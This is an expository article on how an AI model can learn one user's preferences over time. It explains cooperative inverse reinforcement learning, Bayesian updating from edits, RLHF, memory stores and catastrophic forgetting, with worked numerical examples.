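# Continual learning from a single user and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

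## How an assistant can learn from one person over time

In continual learning from a single user, an AI assistant adapts to one person as the two work together, using that person's corrections, edits, replies and silences. The main formal account of this is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which the person and the assistant share one reward but only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed CIRL in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), with both self-driving cars and personal assistants in mind.

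Suppose a person asks an assistant to draft an email to a client, gets four paragraphs, deletes two and sends the rest. The assistant can see the edit but not the reason for it. She may like short emails, or this client may, or the two paragraphs may have contained a mistake, or she may have been in a hurry. The assistant should record a different lesson in each case. The hard part is judging the lesson's scope, meaning the range of future situations to which it should apply, because the edit alone gives little evidence of that. But if the assistant ignores the edit, she will get four paragraphs again tomorrow. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) make the same point about robots in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. When a person pushes a robot away, the robot should change more than its current movement, because the push is also evidence about the person's preferences in general.

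### Rewards, beliefs and updating

A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the person likes better. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation. Finding a good policy for a known reward function is a well-defined planning problem, though often a hard one. The email assistant doesn't know the reward function, so it has to work with reward parameters and a belief. The reward parameters, written θ, are the unknown numbers or description that determine what the person wants, such as how much they value brevity relative to completeness. The belief is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ.

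Bayes' rule turns an observation into a new belief:

P(θ | edit) ∝ P(edit | θ) × P(θ)

A hypothesis about the person gains weight to the extent that it made the edit likely. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot starts with a belief of one third for each of squares one, two and four. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. If it had started on square two, it would probably have reached the goal, so that starting point loses weight. Its belief about where it is now becomes 10% for square one, 45% for square two and 45% for square four. After a second step east with still no goal in sight, its belief in square four rises to about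 74%. Each observation shifts the belief, but the robot never becomes certain, because any step might have failed.

The arithmetic is the same when the unknown is a person's taste, but the likelihood comes from a different source. The assistant's likelihood, P(edit | θ), has to come from a theory of how people act on what they want, whereas the robot's comes from the mechanics of wheels and corridors.

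### From behaviour to reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a program searches for a policy that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) derived three algorithms for this and found that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, which is still a problem. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits all behaviour, because no action is then worse than any other. As a rule of thumb, they preferred the reward function that best separates what the person did from what she might have done.

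IRL also doesn't specify how an assistant should use the reward it infers. A robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it shouldn't want coffee itself. The assistant's goal should remain the person's reward, even as its estimate of that reward changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also object that classic IRL assumes the person acts as if no one were learning from her, which leaves no room for teaching.

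Early IRL assumed that people act optimally. They don't, and the usual repair is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action | θ) = exp(β × value of the action under θ) / sum of the same expression over all available actions

β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. If two options differ in value by 1, she chooses at random when β = 0, picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1, and picks it more than 99% of the time when β = 5. An assistant should therefore learn more from an edit when β is higher. A single edit rules out most alternatives if β is high but barely changes the assistant's belief if β is low. Because β multiplies the value, the assistant can't tell from choices alone whether a person is careless or has only a weak preference.

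*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes this as the standard model of human choice, usually with a fixed β, and argues for letting β vary with how trustworthy each judgement is likely to be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the model is convenient but urges a search for alternatives. The model assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. A more practical problem is that the denominator covers everything the person could have done. That set is known when she picks between two drafts on a screen, but not when she deletes two paragraphs, because nobody recorded the other edits she might have made. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about those alternatives can spoil the inference.

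A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem with states, actions, probabilities for how actions change the state, and rewards, in which the decision-maker cannot see the state and gets only observations that depend on it. For an assistant, θ is part of the unseen state and the person's edits are observations. Kaelbling and colleagues show that a properly computed belief, which is a probability distribution over states, contains everything useful in the history, so the assistant could in principle keep the belief and discard the old emails. They also stress that a POMDP does not separate actions that gather information from other actions. Asking "shorter for everyone, or only for this client?" takes the person a few seconds and may save her a month of edits, and an optimal policy accounts for both.

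### What the assistant knows before it meets anyone

A language-model assistant does not usually have an explicit distribution over θ. Its way of responding comes largely from preference training, whose standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages. The developer first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model, a network that predicts which answer they will prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the assistant to give answers that score well on the reward model, with a penalty for differing too much from the first-stage model.

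The formula for the comparisons is the noisily rational model with two options and β set to 1, which is why *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) can review the whole field as a branch of IRL. Unlike in the email case, the choices come from people other than the user. For InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Most comparisons had a label from only one contractor. The result was a single model for all customers.

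Liu and colleagues point out that the standard formula assumes all raters share a single preference mechanism, and that ignoring their differences biases the learned reward. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, examined the chat histories of 5,000 ChatGPT users and found that 36.0% clearly preferred concise answers and 49.9% expansive ones, so no default length suits both groups. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of merging such preferences is neutral between values. It draws on Arrow's impossibility theorem from voting theory, but concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over directly. The practical case for adapting to individuals does not depend on the theorem. Ouyang and colleagues had already accepted that no single system can match everyone's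 preferences at once.

### Three places to keep a lesson

After the person shortens her email, what the assistant learns from the edit can stay in the current conversation, be saved in a memory store, or be used to update the model's weights.

Keeping the lesson in the conversation needs no extra machinery. The model reads the preceding text, called its context, before each reply, so the edit can shape the next draft. The person can scroll up to see what she said, and can cancel the lesson by contradicting it or opening a new conversation. The lesson lasts only as long as the session, and sometimes less, because models tend to underuse information from the middle of a long context, according to *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026).

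A memory store is text or records that software saves outside the model and inserts into later conversations. These memories can last for years. Because they are usually text, the person could in principle read all of them, though products differ in what they show. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory summary as a high-level view that may omit details the assistant can use. According to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work*, deleting a chat does not delete any saved memory that came from it. Ding and colleagues treat deletion from a store as a change to what the system retrieves rather than as erasure, since summaries made from the deleted item may remain. Of the works they surveyed, 27 offered any way to return the system to an earlier state. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how stale and low-quality entries come to dominate what the system retrieves, so a memory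 store needs some deliberate way of forgetting.

The weights are the numbers inside the network that training sets. A weight update takes up no room in the context and persists until further training overwrites it or someone restores an older copy, but nobody can read it like a note. Ding and colleagues write that weights have "no tombstone", meaning no marker that a fact has been deleted, and no record of which update caused which behaviour. An adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained while the base model stays frozen, makes updates easier to undo. If each person has their own adapter, deleting it removes everything the assistant learned about them through training, but it can't remove one bad lesson and keep the good ones. Weight updates also undercut safety testing, because many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model, as the keynote *What happens after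 we solve continual learning?* notes. Tests run at release don't cover the version produced by six months of one person's edits.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared learning through the context with learning through the weights. They gave a small open model 109 tasks in four environments, from a code repository to a simulated laboratory, and let it learn from its own earlier attempts. Average success was 28.8% with no learning, 37.0% with reinforcement learning on the weights, 49.4% with stored past attempts replayed in the context, and 51.6% with both. With replay, however, the model more often skipped checks that the task at hand needed, such as running a database query before submitting it, which is another instance of the scope problem, although no person was involved.

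Context did better than weight updates in these results, on tasks where an automatic grader scored 16 parallel attempts in every round. A person who shortens an email supplies one example and no score. Reinforcement learning would have far less to learn from, so the 37.0% probably overstates what weight updates could achieve with a single person's edits.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a neural network on new data can make it much worse at things it could already do. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) traces the literature on it back to 1989. An assistant trained for months on one person's emails might get worse at the spreadsheets she asks about twice a year. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measures forgetting by training a model on several tasks in sequence. For each earlier task, it subtracts the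 model's accuracy just after learning that task from its final accuracy, then averages the differences, so a negative result means forgetting.

A model can still forget when its weights don't change. In the same experiments, a method that only rewrites the model's standing instructions gained almost 40% on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. But the knowledge may remain even when performance drops. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* cites cases where a different prompt, or brief practice on a few old examples, restored the ability. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* describes the opposite failure, catastrophic memorizing, in which the model fails to overwrite what is no longer true. For example, an assistant with this problem would keep writing short, casual emails for someone whose new job requires long, formal ones.

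### One user or all users

Learning for one user is different from learning from all users, though people often confuse them because both can start from the same conversation. ChatGPT does both. Its memory is used for the person whose chats it came from. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* explains that a separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", allows the company to train future models on chats and saved memories. Under that setting, the shortened email is added to a vast amount of other people's data. It may make a later model's writing very slightly shorter for everyone and have no effect on the next draft the user asks for.

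Jin and colleagues combined model weights shared by all users with a written description of each user's preferences. They used a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which 26.51% of user messages were further attempts at a request that included some feedback. They trained one model on many users' replies and gave it a short description of the user's preferences to read alongside each request. Gains from such training are evidence that replies from many users, taken together, carry a usable signal, but they don't show that one person's replies would be enough.

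Data pooled from many users are plentiful, but they describe an average that may fit no one. Learning from one user's data avoids this problem, but the data are scarce, and there are no other raters to dilute a careless edit. If the assistant learns something wrong, though, the mistake affects only that user.

There are several kinds of evidence on learning from a single user. Proofs about assistance games hold when their assumptions about the person are true, which is seldom easy to check. In experiments, many of them with simulated people, researchers know the true θ and can score the assistant against it. Tests of remembered preferences assume the preference has already been learned and examine how the assistant applies it. Observation of deployed products covers real people over months, but researchers don't know the true θ, and often the users don't either, so there is nothing to compare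 the assistant's estimate with.

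## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a game between person and assistant

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed CIRL to fix two problems with IRL. The assistant could end up trying to get coffee for itself, and the model didn't allow for the person to teach. Keeping the person's reward as the assistant's objective solves the first problem, but allowing for teaching required a new model. IRL assumes the person makes coffee as efficiently as she can, which teaches the assistant little. Someone who wanted the assistant to take over would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and tell it what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. The assistant might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup and get it wrong.

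Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore modeled the person and the assistant as players in one game, in which the person's reward is the score for both. They call the person the human (H) and the assistant the robot (R). Later papers often call a CIRL game an assistance game.

### The rules

The game has eight elements, shown here with the email assistant as the example.

| Element | Meaning | For the email assistant |
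|---|---|---|
| S | World states, which both players see | The drafts and the inbox |
| A^H | The person's possible actions | Editing, sending, replying, doing nothing |
| A^R | The assistant's possible actions | Drafting, asking, waiting |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | How a draft changes after an edit |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters; only the person sees the true θ | How much she values brevity relative to completeness |
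| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | How good the result is for her |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and θ, which both players know | What people tend to want from emails |
| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 | How much next month's emails count today |

The game starts with a random draw of the initial state and θ from P₀. Only the person sees θ. At each step, the person and the assistant both observe the current state and choose an action. They then receive the same reward, each sees what the other did, and T gives the next state. The assistant's policy can depend on all past states and actions but not on past rewards, which the assistant can't see. If it could see them, it could often work out θ from them and would need the person's behaviour much less.

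The aim is to find a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. No separate bonus for teaching or learning is needed, because the person receives more reward when the assistant understands her. This gives her a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to watch and ask questions.

Economists study a similar relationship in principal–agent models, where an employer designs incentives for an employee who has their own goals. In CIRL, the assistant's only goal is to maximize the person's reward, and the only obstacle is that it doesn't know θ. This is a strong assumption, and CIRL provides no method for building a real system that satisfies it.

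### Why the assistant needs only its belief

Planning for two players who see different things is usually very hard, because each has to reason about what the other has seen. The general problem, a decentralised POMDP, is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. A CIRL game is easier because the only private information is θ, which the person learns at the start and which never changes.

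Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem with one decision-maker. They introduce a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a decision rule, such as "if you like short emails, delete two paragraphs; if you like long ones, send the draft as it is". The person applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator updates its belief about θ from her action. They prove in Theorem 1 that every CIRL game has such a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, in which the coordinator can match the expected reward of any pair of policies. With 1,000 world states and 10 possible values of θ, the POMDP has 10,000 hidden states, however long the game lasts.

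It follows that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the person's actions depend on those two and on θ itself. As in any POMDP, the assistant can discard the history of actions. The person has to track the assistant's belief because teaching something is useful only if the assistant hasn't already learned it. In the game she can work out that belief, since she knows the prior and has seen everything the assistant has seen, but with a real assistant she would have to guess it.

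The optimal pair is also the best the two could do if they agreed on a plan before the person saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that finding this pair doesn't solve the game in practice, because nobody can program the person. If a game has several optimal pairs, the person may follow one while the assistant follows another. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a version in which the two play repeatedly. The person sees a hidden state of the world, and the assistant sees only her actions. The paper measures "assistance regret", the gap between what the two earn and what the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight, and gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for such games.

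Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* reports that Hadfield-Menell has also presented CIRL as a definition of joint rationality for a person and an AI system, while acknowledging that it clearly differs from reality. This definition describes the best achievable result, but not how a person and an AI system new to each other would reach it.

### Paperclips and staples

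The other two theorems concern apprenticeship, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model as a CIRL game with a learning phase, in which the players take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the assistant acts alone. Their example is a person who wants office supplies. To her a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ somewhere between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The assistant then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. The reward is

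θ × (number of paperclips) + (1 − θ) × (number of staples)

and at the start the assistant considers every value of θ equally likely.

By Theorem 2, the assistant does best after the learning phase by acting as though θ were the mean of its belief. Suppose the person makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the assistant sees two staples, its belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Making 90 staples then has an expected reward of 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for making 50 of each and 15 for making 90 paperclips, so the assistant makes 90 staples. The mean is enough here because the reward is linear in θ. In general, the assistant maximises the average of the reward functions it considers possible.

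As a result, uncertainty can have no effect on behaviour in the deployment phase. An assistant that is certain θ is 1/2 and one that gives even odds to 0 and 1 will both make 50 of each. If the person were still available, asking a question could be worth up to 40 to the second assistant and nothing to the first. A later section on the off-switch game covers whether uncertainty also gives an assistant a reason to let the person switch it off.

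Theorem 3 concerns the person's behavior. Much work on apprenticeship assumes an expert demonstrator, who takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores its effect on the assistant. In this example, an expert makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. At exactly 0.5, all three options are worth the same, so only then might she make one of each. An assistant that expects an expert therefore responds to two staples by making 90 staples, to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips, and to one of each by making 50 of each.

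Now take a person with θ = 0.49, who likes staples very slightly more than paperclips. These are her options against that assistant, ignoring discounting:

| She makes | Reward from her items | The assistant makes | Reward from its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

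She gives up 0.02 on her own turn by making one of each, but gains 4.10 on the assistant's turn. The assistant would have correctly inferred from the expert's choice that she prefers staples, but it would have greatly overestimated how much.

The same arithmetic gives the range of θ in which she does better by teaching. For θ below 0.5, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so she should switch to one of each once θ reaches 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should switch to two paperclips above 51/92, or about 0.554. If the assistant learns this policy, it will take one of each to mean that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The mean of that range is 0.5, so the assistant still makes 50 of each. Neither player can then gain by changing policy, so the pair of policies is an equilibrium.

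Theorem 3 states that there are games like this one, in which the person's best response to an assistant that expects an expert is to stop acting like an expert. The theorem doesn't give the size of the benefit, which is very small in this example. Teaching changes the person's choice for only 11% of the possible values of θ. Averaged over all values, it raises the total from 69 to about 69.27, and an assistant that knew θ from the start would reach only 69.28. The benefit is concentrated in people whose preferences are nearly balanced, because an expert's action is the least accurate guide to their preferences.

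### A simulated teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether teaching helps in a larger problem by simulating a robot moving on a grid. The reward at each square was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, with weights θ. Each feature was a smooth bump centred on a known spot. In the first half of each game, a simulated person steered the robot while the assistant watched. The assistant then steered from a random square, using weights it had inferred with a form of IRL that assumes the person's behaviour is noisily rational.

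The simulated person was either an expert or an instructive demonstrator. The expert headed straight for the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the assistant learned where that spot was and little else. In the case that the authors illustrate, the instructive demonstrator visited both of the rewarding areas. It chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward collected along the path. In the second, φ(τ) is how much of each feature the path passes through, and φ_θ is the average the assistant would expect from someone with that θ. The instructive demonstrator gave up some reward to make its single path more typical of someone with its preferences, and η set how much.

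Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 random values of θ and compared the two demonstrators on each. The main measure was regret, the reward the assistant lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. They also measured how far the inferred rewards, and the behaviour those rewards implied, were from the true ones. The instructive demonstrator did better on all three measures, with both 3 and 10 features. Its advantage on the two secondary measures was larger with 3 features. The researchers take this as a sign that fewer parameters are easier to teach.

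A follow-up experiment varied how rational the assistant expected the demonstrator to be. Regret was lowest at intermediate levels of assumed rationality. An assistant that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many values of θ that have the same best path. The same should hold for emails. An assistant that assumes the user edits flawlessly can't distinguish between tastes that would lead a flawless editor to the same edit.

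These experiments used a simulated teacher instead of a human. It had access to the exact θ and the assistant's learning algorithm, and few users know either. The assistant still assumed it was learning from an expert, so these results show the value of teaching a learner that doesn't expect to be taught. An assistant that does expect teaching would interpret the person's actions pragmatically, which matters for how it should interpret a correction.

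### Assistants for hidden goals

The idea of an assistant that doesn't know what the person wants is older than CIRL. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described a hidden-goal Markov decision process in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). At the start of each episode, the person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, from a finite list and keeps it until the episode ends. The assistant sees the person's actions but not the goal, and it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the goal after each action.

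Fern and colleagues proved that planning optimally for this assistant is PSPACE-complete, even when actions have predictable results. They add that the games used in the proof are pathological, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

The result is much more encouraging for helpers whose suggestions the person can ignore. Suppose she accepts any suggestion that suits her goal, and a bad suggestion does her no harm. The assistant can then suggest whatever suits the most goals not yet ruled out. Each rejection rules out at least half of the remaining goals, so with 64 possible folders she never has to reject more than six suggestions. The guarantee requires that her true goal be among those the assistant considers and that the assistant know which actions suit which goals.

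Unlike the 2016 simulation, this work included people. Twelve computer science graduate students moved around a grid to collect objects such as wood or gold, while an assistant tried to open the right door before each move. Two versions of the assistant reduced the number of actions the students took by 55% and 51% on average. Opening doors at random would have reduced it by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have reduced it by 78%. The system assigned the goals, so the researchers could check the assistant against the true goals.

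The assistant in this study began by assuming that people are noisily rational, but after each episode it also revised its model of how its user acts. This helped because the students differed, and some always took the same route whatever the assistant did. The assistant inferred a new goal in each episode and learned the user's habits over many episodes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the hidden-goal problem as a special case of CIRL in which θ encodes the goal. They think the two differ mainly in how they treat the person. Fern and colleagues model her as part of the environment, with a policy that depends on her goal and the state of the world. She therefore never chooses an action because of what the assistant will learn from it, though she can in CIRL.

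### Solving larger games

Theorem 1 keeps the number of hidden states manageable, but the number of actions the coordinator must consider still grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. A decision rule assigns the person an action for every possible θ, so there are |A^H|^|Θ| rules, and the coordinator can pair each with any of the assistant's actions. If both players have three actions, three possible values of θ give 81 combinations and six give 2,187.

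Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the rules. Their algorithm plans backwards from the end of the game, so at each step it already has the assistant's planned response to everything the person might do. Since the person knows θ, the algorithm can work out her best action for each θ separately. In words, the value of an assistant's plan for a given state and θ is

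the reward now + γ × the expected value of the assistant's planned response to whichever of her actions makes that value highest

The planner now searches only the assistant's own actions, which leaves three options instead of 2,187 in the larger example, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. The person also no longer has to be perfectly rational, because the planner can replace her best action with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely a noisily rational person is to take each one.

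The test was a cooking game in which the assistant didn't know which recipe the person wanted. With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.111 seconds. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second.

Solving these games also showed what optimal teaching looks like. In one game, the person wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the assistant starts by preparing meat. Under IRL, a person who wants soup picks any of the three ingredients at random, and one who wants a sandwich picks meat or bread. If she picks bread, an assistant that began with even odds becomes only 60% confident that she wants a sandwich. In the CIRL solution, she picks tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes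 a turn, but the assistant can then be sure she wants a sandwich, because she would have picked tomatoes for soup. In a set of games with three ingredients, the CIRL pair always made the right recipe, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

Malik and colleagues then paired simulated people who did or didn't teach with assistants that did or didn't expect teaching. At least in this small game, success depended mostly on whether the person taught, and an assistant designed to expect teaching could do little for someone who didn't. When the person taught, the two made the right recipe more than 90% of the time on average, even if she was only noisily rational. When she didn't, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she was noisily rational. A rational teacher succeeded every time, even with an assistant that expected a rational person who wasn't teaching.

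It is therefore important to know whether real people teach. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot with 12 participants, ten of whom had a technical background. At each of four difficulty levels, each participant played once with a CIRL assistant and once with an IRL assistant. Over all levels the CIRL assistant was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08), and it was clearly better only with five recipes, based on 12 attempts per assistant. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the CIRL assistant. But the researchers had told participants which assistant was a "student" that expected teaching, which may have affected their play and ratings. Many participants nevertheless described acting the same way with both. One said she always picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible, which suggests that some people teach without being asked to.

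All of these games allow far fewer possible goals than a person might have for an assistant. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, while its own game, set in Minecraft, had about 10^400.

### Learning while helping

Many designs for helpful AI have one part that learns what people want and another that acts on it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah, Freire and colleagues call this reward learning and argue that an assistant should do both jobs at once, as in an assistance game. Shah explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The sensible plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her,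 and then add the filling. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts can't form that plan, because the plan depends on an answer it will get only later.

An integrated assistant can also tell which questions are worth asking, because the part of the system that plans actions can predict which situations will come up. A separate learning module can't make that prediction, so it might ask Alice what colour she would paint her house as well as when she likes to have dinner, since both answers reveal something about her reward function. A third benefit is that the assistant can learn from what the person does in the middle of a task. If Alice starts getting out ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl without first watching her bake a whole one.

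Shah and colleagues also show that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with two restrictions: the first phase is only for communication, and the assistant acts alone in the second. Removing these restrictions can't make the best policy worse. They argue that alternating between the learning and acting modules, say every ten steps, doesn't solve the problem because the modules still don't inform each other.

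Shah acknowledges that the argument compares ideal agents. An optimal assistant would have to assign a probability to every reward function Alice might have and plan around all of them, which would take far too much computation. In practice, a cruder system with separate modules could easily work better. Shah also distinguishes what an assistant does from how developers train it. RLHF collects its comparisons before deployment, much like reward learning, but it could still produce an assistant that makes the crust and waits to ask about the filling.

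### One long game

In CIRL, working with one person for months is a single long game. By definition, θ stays the same throughout. The assistant's policy also stays the same, because it specifies a response to every possible history before the first move. Only the assistant's belief about θ changes, so all learning happens by updating that belief, without retraining. Of the places where an assistant can keep a lesson, the belief is most like a memory store, and the policy is like fixed weights.

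An assistant like this can't suffer from catastrophic forgetting, because exact updating never loses evidence about θ. A careless edit also does limited damage, because later edits can shift the belief back as long as the assistant allows for the person making some mistakes. Neither guarantee applies to language-model assistants, which have no exact belief and no policy worked out for every history.

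The drawback is that the designer has to settle a great deal in advance. When the person shortens an email to one client, Θ and P₀ determine how widely the assistant applies that edit. If Θ contains a single weight for brevity, the edit affects every email the assistant writes. If Θ contains an independent weight for each recipient, it affects only emails to that client. If the prior treats the recipients' weights as related, it partly affects emails to other people too. An assistant with only the single weight would settle on a compromise length for everyone, and no number of edits could teach it that she wants short emails for this client and long ones for her colleagues.

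The game also gives the person only one private fact, which she knows from the start, but people keep learning new ones. If the client phones to say that the project is in trouble, she will want a longer email than usual, and an assistant that didn't hear the call may take her edit as evidence about her permanent tastes. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case because it requires θ to be the only thing she knows that the assistant doesn't. It also doesn't cover a person whose tastes change, which calls for a different model.

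## What a single correction tells the assistant

To update its belief about θ when the person shortens an email, the assistant needs a likelihood, meaning the probability that she would make that edit under each possible θ. Solving a CIRL game produces one, because the solution includes a policy for the person, but real people haven't seen the solution. Jeon and colleagues propose a way to write down a likelihood directly, called reward-rational choice, which covers edits, instructions, stops and silence as well as the comparisons that RLHF uses.

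### Feedback as a choice

The recipe treats whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options. The designer has to specify the options and a grounding function, which maps each option to the behaviour it leads to. The grounding function matters because a reward function scores behaviour and has no score for a sentence or the press of a button. The likelihood is then the noisily rational model again:

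P(choice | θ) = exp(β × reward of the behaviour the choice leads to) / sum of the same expression over all the options

A person who presses a stop button gets only the work done so far. If she had done nothing, the assistant would have carried out its whole plan. The press is therefore evidence that the unfinished work is better than the finished plan, and the assistant can also use that evidence in later plans. If she lets the assistant carry on, that is evidence in the plan's favour.

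| What the person does | Her options | What the assistant compares |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two drafts | The two drafts | The drafts themselves |
| Edits a draft | Every edit she could have made | The drafts that those edits would produce |
| Stops the assistant or lets it continue | Stopping, doing nothing | The work so far and the whole plan |
| Gives an instruction | Everything she could have said | The drafts that fit each instruction |
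| Approves or disapproves | Thumbs up, thumbs down | The draft and the one she expected |

The assistant can also interpret an edit more cautiously, as what Jeon and colleagues call improvement, and conclude only that the new draft is better than the old one. This gives it less information, but the designer doesn't have to guess which other edits the user considered.

Jeon and colleagues also justify the noisily rational model. If a designer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average, this model has the highest entropy of all the distributions that match that fact, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger average shortfall means a lower β.

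### Two emails

Suppose the assistant considers three hypotheses about the person. The person first shortens a draft to a colleague, then leaves a long email to a client unchanged. The priors and likelihoods are invented for illustration.

| | Wants all emails short | Wants only emails to colleagues short | No lasting preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Probability of shortening the colleague's email | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
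| Belief after the edit | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Probability of leaving the client's email long | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Belief after both | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.26 |

For the first update, the assistant multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.16, 0.24 and 0.10, and divides each product by their sum, 0.50. With two options and β = 1, the noisily rational model gives a likelihood of 0.8 if the short draft is worth about 1.4 more to her than the long one.

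The edit is good evidence that she has some lasting preference, but not about whether it extends beyond colleagues. The odds of "all emails" against "only colleagues" stay at 2 to 3 after the edit, because both hypotheses made it equally likely. At this point, any view the assistant has about scope comes from its prior. Her leaving the client's email unedited moves the odds to 1 to 6, because the two hypotheses predict different behaviour for that email.

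The client's email also makes the assistant slightly less sure that she wants short emails to colleagues. The probability falls from 0.80 to 0.74, because someone with no lasting preference would probably have left that email unchanged too. If she then shortened another email to a colleague, the probability would rise to 0.92.

An assistant that stores lessons as rules can't record a probability such as 0.48. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's corrections of a coding agent into lasting rules. The system works out whether a correction applies to one project or across tasks, and it creates no active rule while the scope is unclear. This prevents overgeneralising, but it can discard a lesson that isn't in doubt. After the first edit, it's unclear whether she wants short emails to clients, but the assistant has good reason to write short ones to colleagues.

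### Edits with other causes

A correction can reflect no lasting preference for many reasons, and evidence from real edits suggests giving this possibility a substantial prior. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 medical visits for which an AI system had drafted the clinical note. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one ungrounded edit, meaning one based on information the model didn't have, such as a recent test result or an unrecorded conversation. The share of individual edits that are ungrounded may be much lower, since one note can contain many edits. Still, an assistant that treated every ungrounded edit as a preference would often be wrong.

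Jeong and colleagues divide each revision into atomic edits, the smallest changes that each have a single intention behind them. They separate global edits, which most clinicians would want, from personal ones, such as bullet points instead of prose. They want to improve a model for all clinicians, so they filter out personal edits as well as ungrounded ones, which the patient's records don't support. An assistant for one clinician should keep the personal edits, which are the most useful to it, but still filter out the ungrounded ones. In tests with partly synthetic data, models trained on unfiltered edits wrote more unsupported content.

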